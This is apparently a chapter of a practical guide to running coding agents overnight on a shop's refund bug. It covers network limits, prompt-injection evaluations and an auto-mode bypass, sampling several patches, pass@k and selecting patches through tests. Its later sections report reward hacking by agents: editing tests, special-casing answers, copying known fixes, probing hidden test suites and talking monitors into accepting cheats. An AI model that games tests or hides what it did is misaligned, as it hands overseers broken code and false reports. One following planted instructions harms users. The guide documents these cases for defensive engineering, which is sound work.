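OpenAI (2026) published the rules it uses for Codex on its own staff's computers. They permit only cached search, automatically allow a short list of company and login addresses, and block Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Unfamiliar sites need approval. Nobody is awake to give it overnight, so an unattended run should refuse such requests or send them to an automatic reviewer.

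Operators should also keep a record of blocked requests. GitHub's Copilot agent adds a warning to the pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that made the request. The refund fix needs no internet access while the agent works, so even one blocked request would be worth investigating before anyone used the patch.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. A successful attack would have meant real harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud. The testers ran Claude Code in auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer checks the agent's actions, and Codex with its equivalent, Auto-review. They also ran both products without a reviewer.

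| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models without approval checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds. The test provides much less evidence about the benefit of auto mode, because almost every attack on the Claude models failed even without it.

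Zero successes in 720 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But the test repeated each of 72 scenarios ten times, and repeats of one scenario tend to turn out alike. If we count only the 72 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 4%, and that limit applies only to attacks similar to the ones in the test.

Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published the results when it announced that it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios, so it could not prepare for the test in the simplest way, but a customer should still give more weight to a test that neither company paid for.

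Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, or Anthropic might already have fixed the weaknesses these attacks exploit. A determined attacker would also adapt the attacks to the models being tested, which nobody did here.

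Both products also used the same simple browser tool, built by Trajectory Labs. It lacked the protections in the companies' own browser tools, so the results reflect the models more than the complete products. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, where the missing protections matter most.

The results are also out of date. They cover the versions available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since.

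### Independent tests

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted outside confirmation. He was especially worried that a package's manual could tell the agent to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode, with an attack he says works 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, adds that in a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The attack misled Claude about the files it was running, so it isn't a typical prompt injection and doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but the damage to a user would be the same. Rehberger recommends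 running unattended agents in a sandbox and restricting outgoing traffic.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories in which an attacker had altered a file. When a user asked Codex with GPT-5.5 to run the tests, the attack succeeded 45% of the time, and the agent raised an alert in only 2.5% of cases. Against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded 12.5% of the time. The harness made a large difference, since with GPT-5.4 the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex but only 11.8% in OpenCode, another coding agent. These models are older than the ones Trajectory Labs tested.

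The most recent evidence comes from Nakibly and Babo, who replayed their 43 real attacks against five models in November. Three current Claude models and one of two OpenAI models followed none of them. The other OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight (19%), but none once the researchers had removed the hidden text. Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five, the kind of model a company might choose to sort every incoming bug report.

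This supports the finding that strong models now resist most planted instructions. However, the researchers used simulated tools and examined only each model's first response, so they couldn't see how a longer attack would develop. Resistance would also have left the user's legitimate task undone in 22 of the 43 cases, where Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer at all.

Malicious code inside a package or file can do damage even if the model ignores every planted instruction. Network limits still help, because they restrict where the code can send the data it finds. For an unattended run on private code, the operator should set those limits as if the model might fail.

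### Settings for three tasks

The settings below give each agent only the connections its task requires. For the third task, which needs live websites, the shop removes the private data instead.

| Task | What it needs | Setting | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the refund bug | The packages that the shop already uses | Install exact versions during setup, then turn off the network, web search and connected tools | Planted text or malicious code already in the repository or its packages, which could alter the patch |
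| Upgrade the payment service's web framework | New packages and their upgrade notes | Allow only the package registry, with read-only methods and cached search, and check the name and version of every new package | A malicious new release |
| Compare three delivery companies' services | Live manuals and test servers | Use a separate sandbox with no private code, customer data or live keys, and allow only the three companies' sites | Bad advice or harmful code that someone later copies into the shop's code |

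## Generating several solutions

An agent given the same task twice rarely produces the same patch. This makes results less predictable for the operator, but a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. The benefit of generating several candidates depends on why the runs differ, how hard the bug is for the model, and how much each run costs.

### Why runs differ

At each point in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running the model picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. In one run on the refund bug, the model might begin by searching for "refund", and in another by searching for "bundle". The two searches return different files, which lead to different next steps, so the runs become increasingly different.

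Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source projects with hidden tests that decide whether a patch works. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make the model always choose the most likely token, didn't make the runs identical, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer tasks at zero (20.4%) than at a temperature of 1 (31.4%), while Devstral 2 did about equally well at zero and at a low temperature.

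Random sampling doesn't remove mistakes that come from the request, because every run reads the same request. In an example from *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), the bug report pointed to `message.py`, and repeated runs kept editing that file although the fault was in `utils.py`. An operator can get more variety by changing the prompt. For example, the shop could ask one agent to write a failing test first, ask another to list every place that calculates a refund, and leave the suspected file's name out of a third request.

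Using different models may help too, since a bug that one model always misreads may be easy for another. But models also share some mistakes, as Churilov found with invented package names.

### The chance that at least one candidate is right

Researchers measure the benefit of repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice p is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from trial runs.

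Suppose the engineer runs the agent ten times on the refund bug and finds that four of the patches are correct. With n samples, of which c are correct, the standard estimator is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(10, 4) = 210 possible sets of four from the ten patches, and C(6, 4) = 15 of those sets contain only wrong patches. The estimate is therefore 1 − 15/210, or 0.929.

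*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that putting the measured success rate straight into the first formula consistently underestimates pass@k. With the measured 40%, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.870. If the true rate is 40%, a measured rate of 30% lowers the shortcut's result by 11 points, while a measured rate of 50% raises it by only 7. Averaged over many sets of ten runs, the shortcut would give 0.818, while the estimator would give the true value, 0.870. The estimate from any single set can still be too high or too low. Three correct patches would have given 0.833, and five would have given 0.976.

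Pass@k counts a success even if nobody can tell which candidate is correct, so no method of choosing among the candidates can score higher.

### Why an average success rate misleads

Two agents can have the same average success rate but benefit very differently from extra attempts. The first agent in this table has a 40% chance of solving each task. The second solves half of the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the others.

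| Attempts per task | 40% chance on every task | 80% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 4 | 87% | 50% |
| 8 | 98% | 50% |

Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues report that, in one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt and 52.9% with five. If all the tasks had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 88%. All five attempts succeeded on 15.5% of tasks and all five failed on 47.1%, so the number of attempts mattered for only about 37%. The stronger Devstral 2 solved 63.5% with one attempt and 76.2% with five, and the number of attempts mattered for 27% of tasks.

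The shop therefore needs its own records, rather than a benchmark average, to decide how many candidates to request. If past tasks usually ended with four correct patches or four wrong ones, the third and fourth candidates were mostly a waste of money.

### Separate attempts and revisions

The simplest approach is to run separate attempts in parallel. Together they take only as long as the slowest one, and a mistake in one can't spread to the others. But each agent starts from nothing and may repeat another's work.

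The gains also shrink quickly as more agents are added. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a small open model 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, where a program could score every attempt. Twenty separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Teams of ten agents that shared notes did better than the same number of separate agents, and the best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

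When an agent has no reliable program to score its solutions, the result depends on how well another method chooses among them. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that choosing among eight candidates raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2% with the best selection method, but to less than 60% with two others.

The alternative is to revise a single attempt, which keeps everything the agent has learned but can also spoil a correct answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a formula for the trade-off. If p is the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of correct answers that it ruins, then the success rate changes by:

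(1 − p)r − pd

Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and ruins 10% of correct ones. An agent that starts at 40% accuracy gains 14 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses 6.

Yang and colleagues compared revising one program with writing two and choosing between them, using 100 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-Next, an inexpensive model, solved 76 with a single attempt and still solved 76 when it criticised and revised its answer. It solved 82 when it wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the example tests. Across five models, choosing between two programs gained 31 correct answers and lost none.

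Contest problems are much smaller than repairs to a company's code, and a coding agent normally has more evidence than its own opinion. For example, a failed test that shows a refund of $9.99 gives it a specific error to fix. Revision is most promising when the agent has new evidence like this.

Telling an agent to keep working is less reliable. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) kept agents working after the agents tried to stop. Accuracy generally improved at first, then levelled off or fell. Agents also failed some tasks with a larger budget that they had solved with a smaller one. This was partly due to chance, because each budget used a fresh run. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than today's.

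### Branching from an earlier run

A third approach is to return to a saved point in an earlier run and continue differently from there. Ding and Zhang's SWE-Replay does this. The first run starts from scratch. Each later run has a 50% chance of starting from scratch and a 50% chance of branching from an earlier one, in four steps:

1. The system discards earlier runs whose patches broke existing tests.
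2. It groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had read by then, and favours groups that few steps belong to.
3. Within the chosen group, it favours steps where the model wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, since these are likely to be important decisions.
4. It restores the code to its state before that step, and the model writes a new step and carries on.

Ding and Zhang tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Devstral Small 2 in two harnesses, with ten candidates per task. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, while the average cost of all ten runs fell from $1.52 to $1.32 per task. Gemini 3 Pro's cost fell the most, from $2.88 to $2.38, but its score rose only from 75.4% to 75.6%.

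The savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Costs fell by 11% to 17% in all five comparisons on this benchmark. Scores also rose in all five, but by at most 2.2 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. On a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 31% to 38%, but that was a single comparison with one model.

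Branches are also less independent than separate runs. If the first agent misunderstood how the shop stores bundle prices, any branch from a later step starts with the same misunderstanding. A branch also inherits any planted instruction that the first agent read before the branch point. For the refund bug, at least two of the four candidates should start from scratch.

### Comparing sixteen possible next steps

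*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Risa. At every step, Risa has the model propose 16 possible next actions and carries out one of them. It attempts each task four times this way and then chooses one of the four patches.

Risa works with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many internal parts, called experts. It records which experts the model uses for each action and treats that record as a fingerprint of the kind of work the model was doing. While the agent is exploring the code, Risa chooses the proposed action that differs most from the agent's recent ones, to avoid repetition. Once at least two of the proposed actions would edit the code, Risa favours an edit that resembles the others. At the end, it submits whichever of the four patches has the fingerprint that best matches the other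 three.

The main test used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on SWE-bench Verified, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Picking one of the four patches at random solved 44.9% of tasks on average, and Risa's choice solved 48.2%. At least one of the four was correct on 60.9% of tasks. Choosing the patch whose changed lines overlapped most with the others solved 48.0%, so the fingerprints added almost nothing to the final choice.

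All of those figures come from runs that Risa steered. A smaller test on about 200 tasks compared steered runs with ordinary ones, using a selector that compared the text first and used fingerprints to break ties. With gpt-oss-120b, both sets of runs scored 55.3%. The ordinary runs contained a correct patch more often (71.9% of tasks, compared with 65.3%) and needed about a sixteenth as many generated tokens per step. However, on a set of 80 hard tasks, steering raised the share of attempts that produced a patch from 79% to 94%.

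At medium effort, Risa generated about 360,000 tokens per task. It also requires access to the model's internal records, which rules out closed models such as Claude. An operator who can use that many tokens per task would probably do better to start with ordinary attempts and a good selector.

### What current products offer

Codex's cloud service has the most direct option for generating several solutions. According to OpenAI's *Command line options*, the `--attempts` setting runs one to four attempts at a task, which OpenAI calls best-of-N. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) explains that each attempt has its own container and a fresh copy of the repository. The user compares the results and applies one of them.

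Codex can also continue an earlier session with `codex resume` or start a new thread from it with `codex fork`. OpenAI describes a fork as preserving the transcript, so an operator who wants a true branch should also make sure the files return to the same point.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a `/best-of-n` command that gives one task to several models. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes each model working in its own worktree, a separate copy of the project's files. The user picks a winner, and Cursor doesn't merge anything automatically. The operator should confirm in the logs that each run used the intended model, because a fault that sent every run to the same default model would remove the variety without any obvious sign.

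A worktree keeps the agents from editing the same files, but it isn't a sandbox. The agents may still share a test database, and Cursor's sample setup scripts copy a project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords and keys, into every worktree. Cursor also deletes older worktrees automatically, keeping 25 per computer by default, so developers need to save rejected candidates elsewhere if they might be useful later.

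Other tools run agents in parallel without a built-in contest between them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can give each session its own worktree. Zed's *Parallel Agents* describes independent threads in the Zed editor, each with its own conversation history. The operator can produce several candidates with these tools by giving each agent the same task.

### What four candidates cost

Suppose a run on the refund bug takes 40 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 of them written by the model. The harness sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.64 million tokens in total. Only 80,000 of these are new, and the other 1.56 million are repeats of earlier text. Yang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If the provider charges a tenth of the input price for repeated text, one run costs:

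- New input: 80,000 tokens at $4 per million, or $0.32
- Repeated input: 1.56 million tokens at $0.40 per million, or $0.62
- Output: 20,000 tokens at $20 per million, or $0.40

The total is $1.34, or $6.96 without the discount for repeated text. This is realistic, since Opus 5.5 averaged $1.93 per task on 30 command-line tasks in Yang and colleagues' tests.

| Plan | Model cost | Chance of at least one correct patch, if each separate run has a 40% chance |
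|---|---|---|
| One run | $1.34 | 40% |
| Two separate runs | $2.69 | 64% |
| Four separate runs | $5.38 | 87% |
| Eight separate runs | $10.75 | 98% |
| One run and three branches from its halfway point | $3.84 | Below 87%, unless the first half was a good start |
| One run of 80 steps | $3.97 | Above 40% only if the extra steps help |

Reading the four patches costs far more than generating them. If each takes 15 minutes to read and the engineer's time costs the company $80 an hour, reading them all costs $80, about 15 times as much. Generating four candidates is good value only if tests and a selector eliminate most of them before the engineer reads the rest.

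### When to pay for one longer run

An 80-step run costs almost as much as three 40-step runs, because each step resends a longer history. The longer run also spends the whole budget on one approach. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours only raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Taking the better of two 6-hour attempts was a better use of the same 12 hours, because scores varied widely from run to run.

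A longer run is better when short ones fail because they run out of steps. If a task needs 70 steps, four runs limited to 40 steps each will produce four unfinished patches. *SWE-Master* (2026) points out that more steps also let an agent explore more of the repository and write more tests. Continuing a run also makes sense when its patch is nearly right, for example if 400 of the shop's 401 tests pass and the last failure has a clear cause. If there is no way to tell good candidates from bad ones, extra candidates raise pass@k without improving the patch the shop uses.

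Before paying for more attempts, the operator should also check the price of a better model. On Yang and colleagues' contest problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 with one attempt at 1.3 cents per problem, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 97 with two attempts at 5.2 cents. On the 30 command-line tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 13 with one attempt, and none of the cheaper models solved more than 3 with any method.

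For the refund bug, four separate runs with a limit of 80 steps each are a sensible choice. A run that finishes in 40 steps still costs only $1.34, and one that needs more steps can continue to 80.

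## Testing each solution by running it

By morning, the four runs have produced four patches, each with a message that the refund bug is gone. The agents tested their work, but in sandboxes they had been changing for hours and with tests they could edit. The engineer needs to test the patches again in an environment that no agent has touched.

### The procedure

For each candidate, the engineer (or a script) should:

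1. Start a fresh sandbox from the snapshot that the four runs started from. A package or database record that an agent left behind could make a patch pass here and fail everywhere else.
2. Apply the patch and nothing else from the run. If the patch changes any test files or test settings, put the originals back and note the change for the reviewer.
3. Run the shop's 400 existing tests as regression tests, which check that what worked before still works.
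4. Run the reproduction tests, which should fail while the bug exists and pass once it is fixed. Each should first run on the old code. A test that passes there doesn't detect the bug, and one that fails because of a mistyped file name doesn't either.
5. Build the product, then run a type checker, which finds code that uses the wrong kind of value (such as text in place of a number), and a security scanner, which looks for dangerous patterns and packages with known flaws. Only warnings that the old code didn't produce count against the patch.

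A correct patch can fail a regression test. For example, if an old test requires a refund of $3.33 for the third mug, some correct fixes will fail it. A person should decide whether to change that test, because an agent allowed to rewrite the tests its patch fails can make any patch pass.

### Unstable tests

Some tests, known as flaky tests, pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. Common causes are clocks, random numbers, slow services and tests that affect each other when they run in a different order. Suppose ten of the shop's tests each fail at random 2% of the time. A correct patch would then fail at least one of them in about 18% of test rounds (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

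The engineer can find these tests by running the whole suite many times on the old code. A test that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs, and a 95% chance in 60 runs.

When a normally stable test fails for one candidate, the engineer should repeat it, perhaps 20 times, on both the old code and the patched code. Rerunning it only until it passes is a mistake, because the patch may cause an occasional failure, for example when two refunds for one order arrive at once. Three failures with the patch and none without it could still be chance, but would justify reading the patch closely.

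Other tests, like the one that needed a currency service, fail every time because of the sandbox. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own AI evaluations, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for reasons like this.

### Nemotron-Cascade's pipeline

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe a complete testing pipeline that NVIDIA built for two small models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. For each SWE-bench Verified task, it works as follows:

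1. The model writes up to 32 candidate patches.
2. It also writes 40 reproduction tests. Each prints "Issue reproduced", "Issue resolved" or "Other issues".
3. The pipeline runs the existing regression tests on every candidate and filters the candidates by how many they pass.
4. It runs a selection of the reproduction tests on the most promising candidates.
5. It returns the patch with the highest combined pass rate. A majority vote settles ties, and if that fails, the shortest patch wins.

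| Model | One attempt | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| 14B | 43.1% | 53.8% |

For the 8B model, majority voting without the tests levelled off at 39% to 40%, so running the tests added about 4 points. But at least one of the 32 candidates was correct on 57.7% of tasks, so the pipeline captured less than a third of the improvement a perfect selector would have achieved.

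One possible weakness is that the model sees a candidate patch when it writes a test, and is instructed to check the specific functions or lines that the patch changes. This helps it write a test that runs, but the test may repeat the patch's mistakes. If the patch handles only $10.00 bundles, the test may check only those. Writing at least some tests from the bug report alone would be safer.

### Correct patches that fail and wrong patches that pass

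SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding agents, and its scoring resembles the shop's procedure. A patch has to pass regression tests and tests that failed before the original fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults in those tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

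The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests so narrow that they required one particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

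The 59.4% applies only to these tasks, which were the hardest in the benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could have accounted for most of the remaining failures.

Models can sometimes pass an unfair test because they have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a setting from a later release of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, although the task description didn't ask for it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch now labels it "Flawed".

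The opposite error, a wrong patch that passes, is harder to notice because nothing fails. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it with two sets of tests for each of 30 large programming tasks. Agents could run the first set, which checked features one at a time. The second set was hidden from them and combined the same features as a real user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Large gaps were more common on bigger programs, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size.

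Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong, since an agent that isn't gaming the tests can still build two features that don't work together. But some cases are almost certainly reward hacking, such as the agent that was asked to write a compiler and produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. In either case, the remedy for a shop is to include tests that combine features, such as returning a bundle that the customer bought with a discount code.

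### Test gaming

Test gaming means making the checks pass without doing the task. An agent working on the refund bug could do it in several ways:

- **Editing the test**, so that it accepts $9.99.
- **Special-casing**, by adding code that recognises the test's order and returns the right answer for that order only.
- **Changing what "equal" means**, by returning an object that the program treats as equal to any amount.
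- **Counting calls**, so that the same request gets a different answer the second time.

On benchmarks, an agent can also copy the published fix from the project's version history or the web.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this without guessing at the agent's intentions. The researchers took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written request. In the "one-off" version, one expected value was wrong, while in the "conflicting" version, the tests required two incompatible results. The researchers discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass. They told agents to follow the written request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by breaking these instructions.

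GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a mix of all four methods listed above. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of one-off tasks built from short contest problems, so a low cheating rate on small exercises is little evidence of how often a model will cheat in a full repository.

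Few employers set impossible tasks on purpose, but OpenAI's audit found tests that no solution based on a reasonable reading of the request would pass. An agent that encounters such a test faces the same choice as one given a deliberately impossible task.

Models from 2026 still cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when told not to. The older Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another coding benchmark. These rates depend heavily on the tasks, so they can't show whether agents in general are improving. Evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. SpecBench's gaps were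 smaller for stronger models, but newer Claude models copied more from the web and version history.

### Copying the fix

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for Cursor, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. An auditor model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where Claude had found the known fix instead of working it out. Claude usually found it on the web, and sometimes in later commits that the benchmark's builders had left in the repository. When Cursor removed the history and restricted the network, Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

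The same leak can affect training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) reports that the score of a model in training at the AI company Poolside jumped by 20% over a weekend because the task environments contained the projects' full history.

Removing the answer doesn't stop agents from looking for it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult tasks in an environment with no network access and no later project history. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the file system. Some of the searches Gui counts, such as listing installed libraries, can also be ordinary engineering, so the totals may be somewhat high.

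Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, which is surprising after Jain's result. However, the model could find the answer with a web search in Jain's runs, whereas in Gui's it would have had to search a sealed machine. The prompts also differed, and Jain found that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased cheating.

The refund bug has no published fix to copy, but an agent may find the final tests if a colleague has saved them on another branch of the repository. The shop should keep those tests out of every copy of the repository that the agents can read.

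### Defences

Zhong and colleagues measured several defences on their impossible tasks:

| Defence | Effect on cheating | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell almost to zero | Agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Fell, especially for Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | Special-casing and the other tricks still work |
| Tell the agent to stop and report a faulty test | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on contest problems | On repository tasks, a strict prompt only reduced it from 66% to 54% |
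| Let the agent end the run by flagging the task for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Opus 4.1 |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Fell from 38% to 33% on average | Success on legitimate tasks fell from 83% to 80% |

The shop can combine the first two. The agents get the 400 regression tests as read-only files, so they can still learn from failures, and the engineer keeps the final reproduction tests elsewhere. Letting an agent flag an impossible task takes almost no effort and gives the agent an honest way to finish. The engineer also learns that a test may be wrong.

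Instructions can also reduce attempts to copy existing solutions. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models on two benchmarks. With the ordinary prompt, the models tried to find or recall the existing solution in 55% to 91% of runs. Cutting off network access barely changed how often they tried, although fewer attempts succeeded on one benchmark. Adding an instruction to work only from the provided repository, without outside sources or remembered solutions, reduced attempts to between 1% and 14% of runs.

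How well an instruction against cheating works depends heavily on its wording. In an older METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, adding "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer intended. An instruction is worth including, but the operator shouldn't rely on it.

Hidden tests can leak too, because the candidate solution runs alongside them. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. The final sandbox should therefore have no network connection, and the results should go to the engineer instead of back to the agent for another try.

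The last defence is to check the edits themselves. A script can list every change to a test file. It won't recognise special-casing in ordinary code, but a second model may. Shetty and Jain (2025) run a benchmark for speeding up software. When a candidate passes, they give a model the tests, an expert's patch and the candidate's patch, and ask it to look for cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a judging model was very good at detecting clear cases on contest problems, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only a little.

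Cheating is harder to detect on larger tasks. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. One cheating agent explained that its change was for "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this. Newer models are probably better judges, but a software team should still use hidden tests, because their results don't depend on the agent's explanation.

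### The four refund candidates

The shop's engineer has three reproduction tests. The first, which the agents could read, returns the three mugs from a $10.00 bundle and checks that the refunds total $10.00. The second is hidden and does the same for all 9,901 prices from $1.00 to $100.00. The third, which a model wrote after seeing candidate A's patch, requires refunds of $3.33, $3.33 and $3.34, in that order.

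The old code fails all three. It gives the wrong total for 6,601 of the prices, because rounding loses or adds a cent whenever the price in cents isn't divisible by three.

| Check | A: last mug gets whatever remains | B: same method, but also changes single mugs | C: adds a cent if the bundle costs $10.00 | D: first mugs get the spare cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 regression tests | All pass | 2 fail | All pass | All pass |
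| $10.00 bundle | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every price (hidden) | Pass | Pass | Fail: 6,600 prices still wrong | Pass |
| Exact refunds in order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Build, type check, security scan | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

C uses special-casing. It passes every test its agent could see, so without the hidden test it would look as good as A. Anyone who read the patch would also find a condition that mentions $10.00, which no general fix needs.

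D is correct because its refunds of $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33 add up to the right total, which is all the request required. The third test is too narrow because the model copied A's order of refunds into it, so the engineer deletes the test.

Before that deletion, C and D had each passed 402 of 403 tests, so a ranking by pass rate would have placed C, a cheat, level with D, a correct fix. The engineer has to find out why each test failed before rejecting a candidate. Here, doing so rules out B and C, leaving a choice between A and D.

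## Choosing one solution

Testing has cut the shop's four candidates to two, A and D, and the shop can merge only one. Whatever makes that choice is called a selector, and it can be a set of tests, a vote, a model or a person. Most selectors fall well short of the limit that pass@k sets.

### What imperfect tests can achieve

The simplest selector runs the tests on every candidate and picks at random among those that pass. It can pick a wrong candidate if one passes. Suppose 40% of the agent's candidates are correct, and 95% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones pass the tests. Of 100 candidates, 38 are correct and pass, and 12 are wrong and pass, so a passing candidate is correct 76% of the time (38 out of 50).

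Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of returning a correct patch from N independent candidates:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that a candidate is correct and passes (0.38), and s is the chance that it passes, whether or not it is correct (0.50). The part in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 100% as N grows. The first part, a/s, stays at 76% however many candidates there are.

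The table compares this task with a harder one, on which only 5% of candidates are correct.

| Candidates | 40% correct: returns a right patch | a wrong patch | nothing | 5% correct: returns a right patch | a wrong patch | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 12% | 50% | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| 4 | 71% | 23% | 6% | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| 16 | 76% | 24% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

Extra candidates help on tasks that the model can often do. On tasks it usually can't do, they mostly increase the chance that a wrong patch passes the tests. With one candidate, the agent usually returns no patch for a hard task, so the engineer knows that the bug is still there, but with 16 it usually returns a wrong patch that has passed every test.

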